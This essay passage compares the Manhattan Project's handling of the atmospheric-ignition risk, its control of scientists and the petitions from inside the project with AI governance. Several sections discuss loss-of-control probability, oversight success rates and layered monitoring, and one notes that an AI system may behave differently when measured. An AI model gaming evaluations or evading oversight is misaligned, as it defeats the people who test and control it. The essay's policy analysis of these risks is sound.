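Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they couldn't exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn. They wanted more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Exaggerating the inputs had protected them against errors in those numbers, but not against having left out a process.

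Bethe's article gave a separate check on this. The elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, whose centres he put at 20 million degrees. If their nuclei reacted readily at any temperature up to that, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. He admitted that this argument depended on theories about the inside of stars, and treated it only as supporting evidence.

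The experiments and a full recalculation were both reassuring, but they came after Trinity. In the 1950s, Oak Ridge got an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke report that the nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller also asked another group to redo the whole calculation from first principles, and it reached essentially the same conclusion.

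### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that Compton had been willing to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below about three in a million. She quoted him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. On that view, even the fear of a German bomb could not justify a serious risk of extinction.

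It is doubtful that anyone used such a threshold. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. The figure also varies between sources. Nautilus gives three in a million, Horgan gives one in three million, and an AI paper that borrows the story gives three in 100,000, 90 times Horgan's figure.

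The physicists calculated a ratio of energy losses to gains, which is not a probability. To turn it into one, they would have had to estimate how likely they were to have made a mistake. Able physicists did make large mistakes in this field, including Frisch, Peierls and Heisenberg, who all misjudged the critical size of a bomb. If there was one chance in a thousand of a serious error in the ignition argument, and one such error in a hundred would have meant disaster, the chance of disaster from such errors alone was ten in a million.

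Bethe rejected the idea of a threshold. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s. Soon after the war he had been a little more careful, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reproduces a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein, who suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and was playing down the concerns of 1945. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because at Trinity they had been making "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was trying to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe, so his letter isn't neutral evidence either.

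A cruder version of the story has reached the AI debate. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, disputes a comment written for the Pacing the Frontier letter. The comment says the project tested its bomb without knowing whether everyone would die, and got away with it. The post calls this entirely false. The claim is certainly misleading, since the leading theorists were confident, with good reason, that the test would not kill everyone. But they went ahead in July 1945 with less evidence than they had ten years later.

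### Who was told

Very few people had any say in this. Bethe remembered "maybe eight physicists or so" in the Berkeley group, and Oppenheimer took the question to Compton. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the risk with civilian authorities. Wartime secrecy explains much of this, but a handful of scientists still both assessed a risk to everyone on earth and decided that the answer was good enough.

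Hitler did hear about the risk of a runaway chain reaction. Albert Speer wrote in his memoirs that he asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end and got no clear answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule, though he sometimes joked about it. Telling a head of state about such a risk is therefore a weak safeguard if the person telling him doesn't understand the science.

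The secrecy outlasted the war. LA-602 stayed classified into the 1970s, and the physicists who measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge weren't told directly why anyone wanted the results. Bethe set out his reasons in a public article in March 1946 and said that any improved bomb would need a detailed new check before its first test. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded that summer's tests in the Pacific, also promised the public that the bomb would "not destroy gravity".

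Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist from another field, wrote to Bethe before those tests. He thought the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. Bridgman was wrong about the danger, but he saw that a sound calculation does little to reassure people who aren't allowed to examine it.

### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that humans lose control of superintelligence the "Compton constant", after Compton. Co-author Max Tegmark, a physicist, wants companies to calculate it before they build such a system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Tegmark himself puts the probability at 90 percent. He hopes that if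 several companies agree on a method and publish their results, this will create political pressure for safety rules.

The paper treats the story of Compton's threshold as apocryphal, so the proposal doesn't depend on it. It also shows why a single figure isn't enough. If companies build a new system at regular intervals *τ*, and each system has the same independent chance *p* of causing a permanent loss of control, the probability of still being in control after time *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). With one new system a year and *p* at 10 percent, that probability falls to one half in under seven years. With *p* at three in a million, it takes about 230,000 years.

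*p* is hard to estimate. Engels and colleagues report that Amodei put it at 10 to 20 percent in 2023, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. They also tried to measure how well a weaker AI system can oversee a much stronger one, and got success rates from 9.4 to 51.7 percent, depending on which simplified game the systems played. They present this as a first step. Informed people's estimates of *p* run from almost nothing to 90 percent, so they can't come from a shared theory.

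A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law covers the danger that a model evades its developer's control, but it doesn't require a probability. Researchers have also proposed a form of safety case, a structured argument that a company's controls are enough to make a possibly hostile model safe to use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has yet demonstrated one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the probability of losing control as "indeterminate". A company could therefore publish a thorough and honest assessment and still be unable to give the probability Tegmark asks for.

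### What follows when there is no bound

The physicists didn't need to know exactly how nitrogen behaved, because an upper limit on the energy gained and a good estimate of the energy lost were enough. AI developers can sometimes argue in a similar way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes what a system could do to undermine control from how often, and why, it would do so. If a model is too weak to escape by any means, developers don't need to know what it would try. But this argument stops working as models become more capable, and by definition it can't cover superintelligence. Safety then depends on how the system will behave, and no theory sets a limit on that. Unlike nitrogen, the system may also work against the people testing it, for instance by behaving differently when it is being measured.

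For people who accept the comparison, this sets a demanding standard. A company that cites the physicists should spell out how it could lose control, assume the worst wherever it lacks measurements, and let outsiders check its reasoning. It should repeat the exercise before each more capable system, as Bethe wanted for each improved bomb. If it can't find a bound on the risk, it shouldn't build the system, because the physicists justified going ahead by having one. A published guess can't replace that bound. A company that puts the risk at 10 percent, more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed threshold, and carries on has admitted the danger without dealing with it. A satisfactory theory may never arrive, and the benefits of superintelligence would then be lost, though weaker systems, for which the capability argument still works, could provide some of them.

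Critics of the comparison are right that this doomsday fear was mistaken. But Bethe answered it with a calculation, and anyone who puts the chance of losing control of AI near zero owes the public an argument that others can check in the same way. Sceptics also have a reason to want better evidence, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* argues would reduce the risk of overreaction as well as of inaction.

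The duty to the people at risk also does not depend on the history of the bomb. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver gave them the choice. Societies do accept some risks without asking each person. American regulators, for instance, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. People who live near a reactor can look up that limit and press their representatives to change it. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could do anything similar in 1945, and no regulator has yet set a limit on the risk from superintelligence.

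## How did the wartime state control its scientists?

Secrecy confined the question of atmospheric ignition to a few physicists. It was one of several ways the US government controlled the people who built the bomb. Some limited what scientists knew, and others made it risky to say what they thought. AI developers now face little of either kind of control from the state. They work for private companies, and many of them criticise their own industry in public. That could change if the government directed their work or owned their employers, as people on both the left and the right have proposed.

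### Army command

Groves and Oppenheimer first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, and Oppenheimer was ready to accept an Army commission. Rabi and Robert Bacher, another physicist working on radar, told him this would ruin the research, because a scientist has to be free to contradict a superior. Groves gave way in early 1943. The University of California ran the laboratory under an Army contract, and the senior scientists stayed civilians. Bacher wrote in his acceptance letter that it would also serve as his resignation if the Army ever took over.

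The scientists won the freedom to argue about physics because Oppenheimer couldn't staff the laboratory without them, and they settled the matter before they moved to a fenced site in the New Mexico mountains. But Groves kept control of the money, the site and its security, and the scientists gained no further say over what the bomb was for.

### What the scientists could know

Groves's main rule was compartmentalisation, under which workers knew only what their own tasks required. He thought it protected secrets and kept people focused on their own jobs. At Oak Ridge, tens of thousands of people ran the uranium plants without knowing what they were making. Many of the young women who watched the dials on the separation machines learned the purpose of their work from the news about Hiroshima.

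Groves wanted the same rule at Los Alamos. Lamperti writes that Oppenheimer and others resisted, insisting that science couldn't be done that way, and achieved considerable openness inside the laboratory. Scientists from different divisions discussed the whole problem at a weekly colloquium, for instance. Edward Condon, the associate director, still found the security rules so damaging that he resigned after about six weeks, when Groves objected to Oppenheimer discussing the work with Compton in Chicago.

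Compartmentalisation could also be dangerous. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found that the staff, who didn't know how enriched uranium behaved, were storing it in ways that might have started a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent the young physicist Richard Feynman to fix the problem. He later recalled saying, on Oppenheimer's advice, that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the material worked. The Army let him explain it to them.

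From late 1943, Army censors also read the mail at Los Alamos. Residents handed in their letters unsealed and could not write about where they were, whom they worked with or what they did. A scientist with doubts about the work therefore couldn't discuss them with a friend outside.

Elected politicians often knew no more than the workers at Oak Ridge. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war contracts, inquired about one of the project's sites. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

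### What they dared to say

Security officers could keep a scientist off the project without giving a reason. Boris Pash, an Army counter-intelligence officer, wanted Oppenheimer removed because of his left-wing past. Groves considered Oppenheimer indispensable and insisted that he get his security clearance. Pash then turned to four of Oppenheimer's students. Lamperti writes that Pash wanted to kidnap, torture and murder them until the FBI dissuaded him, and that he got all four excluded from the project. One of them, Rossi Lomanitz, had been active in a union at the Berkeley laboratory. The Army refused to extend his draft exemption, and he spent the rest of the war as a soldier.

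A few graduate students lost their jobs on the project because of their left-wing politics. Oppenheimer had similar politics but kept his job because he was needed more, as the project's director. He was safe only while the government needed him, and it revoked his security clearance in 1954.

Szilard was the scientist Groves distrusted most. According to the Nuclear Museum, he was "very vocal" about the military's dominant role and its flawed security rules. In October 1942 Compton tried to move him out of the Chicago laboratory, then worried that he might leave the project. Groves responded on 28 October by drafting a letter for the Secretary of War to send to the Attorney General. The letter, printed in Wellerstein's *The plot against Leo Szilard* (2015), called Szilard "an enemy alien" and requested an order to intern him for the duration of the war. Hungary, where Szilard was born, had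 been at war with the United States since June.

Nobody sent the letter. Compton and Szilard reached an agreement, which removed the immediate reason for it. The Army also couldn't expect to finish the bomb before the war ended if it locked up its scientists. And in March 1943 Szilard became a US citizen, so he was no longer an enemy alien. As far as Wellerstein knows, Groves never interned anyone in this way, though he considered it for Hans Halban, another outspoken émigré. But Szilard's biographer William Lanouette, in a comment under Wellerstein's post, says that Groves recalled going to the Secretary's office to try to have Szilard interned, so Groves may have been more serious than the unsent draft suggests.

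Unlike the unsent letter, the surveillance could have silenced Szilard, because he probably noticed it. Agents followed him around Washington in 1943. Gene Dannen, who has collected Szilard's petitions, says they also searched his rooms without warrants and monitored his mail and telephone calls. Groves ordered the investigation to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", arguing that one letter or call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. By that reasoning, no amount of innocent behaviour could have cleared Szilard. Files from 1945 suggest that Groves was still trying to build an espionage case against Szilard while he was circulating his petition against using the bomb.

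Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall were passing secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Lamperti blames the security agents' obsession with left-wing politics for their failure to catch them. That criticism is fair, but Groves could have answered that the openness Oppenheimer won made Fuchs far more useful to the Soviets, because a physicist confined to one task would have known much less.

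The state also controlled scientists by hiring them. In February 1942 Vannevar Bush wrote to Navy security about Arthur Compton, whom the Navy wouldn't clear because he had signed too many petitions. Bush said he would often rather take on a doubtful man, under oath, than "leave him entirely without control". He thought that if the bomb began to look practical, the government should hire almost every American physicist who knew the subject and keep them all "under thorough control". Groves later claimed that he had likewise kept Szilard on "at a large salary solely for security reasons". Dannen doubts that this was ever deliberate policy and thinks Groves mainly wanted Szilard's patents.

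### Szilard's patents

Szilard had filed for a patent on the chain reaction before anyone discovered fission, and he later had a claim to the design of the first reactors. According to Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents*, he tried to use this ownership to gain more influence over how the project was run. Groves made him choose between his patents and his place on the project. An Army document in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Manhattan Project* shows that the project ended his employment in August 1943, pending a settlement. Szilard gave up his rights and stayed on the project, but later complained that the government had pressured him.

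The government took control of patents on the project's inventions because officials worried that scientists who owned them might use them to control how their inventions were used, according to a report by the public broadcaster WVIA (2008) based on Wellerstein's research. This is more convincing than the reason Stimson gave after Hiroshima, that the government had moved early to control patents so that the weapon would not fall into enemy hands. Picker (2014), a law professor, finds Stimson's reason odd because an enemy willing to attack the United States would hardly respect its patents. Patents bind people who obey American courts, which in this case meant the project's own scientists and contractors.

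Szilard was therefore the Manhattan Project's closest equivalent to Torenberg's imaginary company that owns the bomb and sets conditions. But he wanted a say in how officials ran the work, and had no veto over the weapon. Since 1910, US law had let the government use a patented invention without permission and pay for it afterwards. An AI company is in a stronger position, because the government can't run a model unless somebody gives it the weights or access to them.

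### Patriotism and soldiers' lives

The state did not need to threaten most scientists. Oppenheimer later said recruits understood that the work might decide the war, and that a sense of "excitement, of devotion and of patriotism" prevailed among them. Szilard shared this feeling. Dannen says Szilard thought leaving the project would be like a soldier deserting, and so believed he had no real choice when Groves demanded the patents. The Army could therefore use his loyalty against him more effectively than it could have used the internment order.

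A billboard at Oak Ridge asked workers whose son would die in the last minute of the war, and told them that minutes counted. The appeal was sincere and had force, since about 12,500 Americans died in the battle for Okinawa in spring 1945. But it depended on the bomb saving soldiers by ending the war sooner. Compartmentalisation made that almost impossible for the workers to check, because they didn't know the invasion plans or what American codebreakers had learned about Japan's peace feelers.

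It is harder to say how far fear suppressed dissent. Szilard kept objecting although agents followed him, and OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an Energy Department history, describes him as "something of a pariah" at the Met Lab for the rest of the war. Others may have seen this and kept quiet, but they would have left little trace in the archives. The effects of secrecy are easier to show. Lamperti reports that security officers let Rotblat leave Los Alamos only if he said he was going for family reasons. Robert Wilson, who had doubts of his own, therefore didn't know that anyone had left on principle.

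### Steps towards a state AI project

American officials have talked about a Manhattan Project for AI much more than they have acted to start one. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, a private citizen, forecast in his essays that the US government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028. He expected companies to join through contracts like those of defence manufacturers, without being nationalised outright, and a few hundred key researchers to move to a secure site.

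The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the advisory body that recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme that November, wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI supplies to have the highest defence priority rating, which obliges a supplier to fill those orders before others. The rating would compel suppliers but not researchers, and the commission has no power to impose it.

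In February 2025, Chris Wright used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to the national laboratory at Oak Ridge. His department later called on social media for a "new Manhattan Project", but neither remark ordered anyone to do anything. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* is a reply to the department's call.

The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 instructs the government. It directs the Energy Department to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-enabled research and to pick at least 20 problems for it. Companies take part by signing agreements, and their researchers still take orders from their employers. By that December, two dozen organisations had signed, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

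In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that invites companies to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that the order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models. It also forbids officials from treating early access as a licensing or clearance requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026).

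Three days later Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger public holding, which *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts at 50 percent of the major AI companies, a portfolio worth about $7 trillion. A stake that size might let the government decide what a company builds, but it wouldn't by itself restrict research to people with a security clearance.

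On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models inside the company, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

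Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its task is to coordinate what the federal government does. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have, and nothing he has announced would let it give orders to AI developers. The government has used other legal means to put far more direct pressure on one company, Anthropic.

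Ackerman (2026), writing from outside the government in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

### What would change for AI developers

If the government went as far as Aschenbrenner expects, AI developers would face several of the wartime controls. Many of the best AI researchers are foreign citizens, and the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. Bush and Groves took in émigrés because they needed them, and a modern project might have to make the same exception. The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter could perhaps still sign such a letter, but they could not reveal the classified facts behind it, and anyone who lost a clearance would also lose their job. Compartmentalisation would especially hinder safety work, because a team looking for hidden faults in a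 model needs to know how other teams trained it, much as the staff at Oak Ridge needed to know what they were storing.

Supporters of state direction can cite the Army's wartime security record. The Army hid a huge industry from Germany, and no AI company has shown that it could keep its weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. But the Army failed to hide the bomb from the Soviet Union. The Soviet case is the better guide because China is today's main rival and already knows that advanced AI is possible. State protection would probably make theft harder without making it rare.

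They also argue that elected leaders should answer for a technology this powerful. Gibbons points out that the heads of AI companies decide alone to release models that could eventually harm millions of people, and she compares this with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Her comparison weakens the case for state control as much as it strengthens it. Nationalisation could replace a few executives with one president, and the wartime project shows how little Congress might know. Truman, then a senator with a mandate to investigate military spending, stopped investigating the project when Stimson asked him to.

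State direction can replace the market deadlines that drive companies to cut corners with diplomatic and military ones, and a scientist who wants more time for safety will find those just as hard to resist. As head of a single national project, Groves had no domestic competitors to beat or investors to please, but in July 1945 he still pressed for the Trinity test to take place in time for Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam.

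Opponents of the analogy rely most on the wartime loss of dissent. Common Dreams argues that secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' concerns, whereas today's warnings about AI are public. "Suppressed" is a little strong, because scientists at the Met Lab did argue and write to their superiors, but secrecy prevented them from appealing to anyone who could have overruled those superiors. Companies can also silence people. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing their shares. The company backed down after those employees told journalists, whereas a Los Alamos scientist who went to the press could have gone to prison.

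Common Dreams also warns of a renewed arms race. The wartime evidence is mixed. Spies' reports on British and American work led Stalin to approve a small uranium programme during the war, but he ordered an all-out effort only after Hiroshima. A state AI project would be much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project and might alarm China as soon as Congress approved the funding, even if the companies had been doing the same research for years.

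Others take positions between the two. In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the industry, and Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replied that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more hostile, and argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety or security. This pattern is a reason for suspicion, but those calls were sometimes right, and after 1945 few Americans wanted private companies to own atomic bombs.

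The wartime record supports one advantage of Khanna's referee, which is that a regulator that does not build the models has less reason to hide their faults. The Army built the bomb, judged whether it was safe to test, kept the secrets and investigated the critics, so a scientist who distrusted the Army had nowhere else to take concerns. If the state did take over building the models, Congress would need its own cleared scientists with access to the whole project, and developers would need a legal right to speak to them without first asking their commanders.

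## What did advice and petitions from inside achieve?

Scientists who disagreed with the government's plans for the bomb had to send their objections through the Army or find a private way around it. Between 1944 and July 1945 a few tried both. They did not stop or delay the bombing of Japan, and their advice had almost no visible effect on what Truman did before Hiroshima, apart from a vague remark to Stalin.

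In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen presents the Met Lab scientists as a model for AI developers. He argues that people who create a revolutionary technology have the expertise and the duty to help society deal with its dangers. That duty may not depend on whether they succeed. But an AI developer deciding whether to write to their boss or to the newspapers needs to know what the scientists' internal memos achieved.

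### Bohr's private diplomacy

Bohr started earliest and had the best connections. When he reached England in the autumn of 1943 and learned how far the project had got, he concluded that the alliance with the Soviet Union would break down after the war and an arms race would follow. Oppenheimer later explained Bohr's thinking in lectures printed in The New York Review of Books. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin about controlling atomic energy together. He envisioned an "open world" in which no country could hide anything that threatened the others. He thought the offer had to come early, because it would look like coercion once the Americans had built up their lead.

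Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt, described Bohr's ideas to the president early in 1944 and brought back a word of encouragement for Bohr to take to London. When Bohr saw Churchill that spring, the prime minister bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr had little chance to speak. Bohr wrote to Churchill on 22 May (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944) to apologise in case he had given the wrong impression, and assured him that responsibility lay "with the statesmen alone". Oppenheimer knew of no reply from Churchill.

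Roosevelt was friendlier, and Bohr left their long talk in late August full of hope. But in September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a note about the bomb. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

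Bohr had suggested a confidential approach to one ally, but the two leaders rejected a proposal to tell the world, which he had never made. He was notoriously hard to follow, which must have contributed to the mistake, and secrecy made it hard to correct because very few people knew about the note. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it, which Churchill sent him with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

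Bohr's plan might well have failed even if Roosevelt had adopted it. Stalin would have had to open his country to outsiders, and Bohr knew how out of character that would be. But Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, so Roosevelt would have given away much less than Churchill feared. The two leaders rejected a plan that had a small chance of avoiding the arms race, when they probably had little to lose by trying it.

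According to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), Einstein suggested to Bohr that they contact leading scientists in other countries themselves, but Bohr thought they should obey the wartime security rules. Bohr wrote another memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945, and Oppenheimer didn't know whether Roosevelt read it before he died on 12 April. A letter from Einstein asking Roosevelt to see Szilard lay unopened on the president's desk.

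### The Franck Report

Szilard then tried to reach Truman, but got an appointment instead with James Byrnes, whom Truman had chosen as his next secretary of state. Szilard wanted to discuss international control, but he recalled that Byrnes was more interested in how having the bomb might make the Russians "more manageable" in eastern Europe.

Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic energy. On 1 June, at Byrnes's suggestion, the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton had been at its meeting the day before and told senior Met Lab staff that the committee existed. Byers thinks Compton did not tell them what it was about to recommend. The staff began writing their own advice on the same question after the committee had made its recommendation.

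The younger scientists had been holding discussions in Chicago for months, in spite of Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. James Franck's committee of seven, which included Szilard, drew on this work. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, argued as follows:

1. Other countries will be able to build atomic bombs within a few years, because their scientists know the basic facts and the United States cannot corner the world's uranium.
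2. A larger American stockpile will not keep the country safe, since an enemy who strikes first could destroy its crowded cities.
3. Safety therefore depends on international control, and what stands in the way is a lack of trust.
4. If control is achievable, a surprise attack on Japan could ruin the chance of it. Few governments would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it.
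5. If control is not achievable, the first use will start an arms race, and the United States should put that off for as long as it can.

The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon and had chosen not to use it. If Japan kept fighting, the Army might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum.

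The argument is clever because its conclusion about a surprise attack is the same whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about international control. Franck and colleagues also made a good forecast. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The fifth step is the weakest because it relied on keeping rivals uncertain whether a bomb would work, and Soviet spies at Los Alamos were already removing much of that uncertainty.

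A reader responsible for an invasion of Japan would also have noticed that the report mentioned the American lives the bomb might save only to say that later dangers might outweigh them. Compton raised this objection in the covering letter he sent with the report on 12 June, warning that holding back would "make the war longer and more expensive of human lives" (Kirstein, 2001, *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*). He also described the report as a plea to outlaw any use of the bomb in war, leaving out the conditions under which it accepted such use.

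Franck's committee wrote that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone". A military censor later changed this in ink on the copies to a milder phrase about "considerations, merely, of military tactics".

### The Scientific Panel's reply

The Interim Committee passed the question to its Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory. The panel answered on 16 June in less than two pages (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*). Its members reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another, and sided with those who wanted to use the bomb to save American lives. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

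There were serious objections to a demonstration. The bomb might fail in front of an audience, only a few bombs would be ready that summer, and an explosion in a desert might not impress the Japanese army. But the four scientists had no way to judge what would make Japan surrender. Oppenheimer admitted at his security hearing in 1954 that they had known almost nothing about Japan's military situation.

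The Scientific Panel ended its June 1945 recommendations by disclaiming any "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" of atomic power. The disclaimer was honest, but it followed advice on exactly those problems. If the panel's members weren't competent to advise against dropping the bomb on a city, they weren't competent to recommend it either. AI developers do the same when they recommend what a government should do with their models and then describe themselves as mere engineers.

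According to OSTI, the Interim Committee accepted the panel's view on 21 June and confirmed that the bomb should be used without warning. Five days later, George Harrison, who ran the committee when Stimson was away, wrote to Stimson about the Franck Report.

The panel had more success with its other recommendation, to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and invite their ideas about cooperation. The Interim Committee agreed that Truman should raise the subject with Stalin. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a powerful new weapon. He did not call it atomic or propose any cooperation, which Oppenheimer described as "carrying casualness rather far".

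### The Met Lab poll

In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, poll its scientists. Each voter read five possible procedures and put the number of their choice in an envelope. Section chiefs then returned the secret question sheets so that Daniels could have them destroyed. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he received 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff he polled.

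| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most effective at bringing prompt surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
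| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

A supporter of the bombing could point out that 131 people (87 percent) chose one of the first three procedures, all of which eventually allowed full use of the bomb. An opponent could reply that 127 people (85 percent) wanted something other than the first procedure, which was to make the most effective attack straight away.

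How to interpret Compton's poll depends on what the 69 people who voted for a "military demonstration in Japan" had in mind, and nobody knows. Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean a limited attack on a military target, with few civilian deaths, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing everything. Under the second meaning, 61 percent of voters backed roughly what happened in August: an attack on a city, three days in which Japan could surrender, and then another attack. Under the first, only 15 percent did. The most popular answer was therefore too ambiguous to give anyone who had already made up his mind a reason to reconsider.

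### Szilard's petition

Szilard had begun collecting signatures before the poll. In the 3 July version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it. He then rewrote it to win more support. In the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, Szilard asked Truman to decide in the light of "all the other moral responsibilities".

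Seventy people signed this version, counting Szilard. They included the physicist Eugene Wigner, an assistant director of the laboratory, and many junior chemists and biologists. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

Kirstein argues that historians have exaggerated the petitioners' opposition, since neither version of Szilard's petition rejected the bomb in all circumstances. He's right about that, but he goes too far in treating the two versions as nearly the same. Szilard first asked for a ban that only a new phase of the war could lift, whereas under the second version Truman could lift it by publishing his surrender terms and waiting for Japan's answer.

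Szilard did not expect his petition to succeed, but he told colleagues in a letter on 4 July that the scientists should go on record however small their chance of influencing events (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*). He noted that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protesting was dangerous in Germany. He wrote that American scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

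That same day, General Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, formerly Frederick Lindemann, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. Their exchange (Groves and Lindemann, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*) could have led to a charge under the Espionage Act if Szilard had given away secrets. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

Other signers took a risk too. Officials later listed them as "important" or "not important". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that few of them kept working in the weapons industry, because some couldn't get security clearance and others objected to the work. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge.

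Wigner took the first version to Oak Ridge, where 18 scientists signed an amended text that asked for a clear warning about a new weapon. Military authorities stopped the petition from circulating there because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. The chemists George Parker and D. S. Ballantine wrote a counter-petition in which they accused Szilard's supporters of endangering security and claimed to speak for people with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific. In a separate letter, Parker wrote that he hoped the bomb would tame "the present hard-booted Russian ego".

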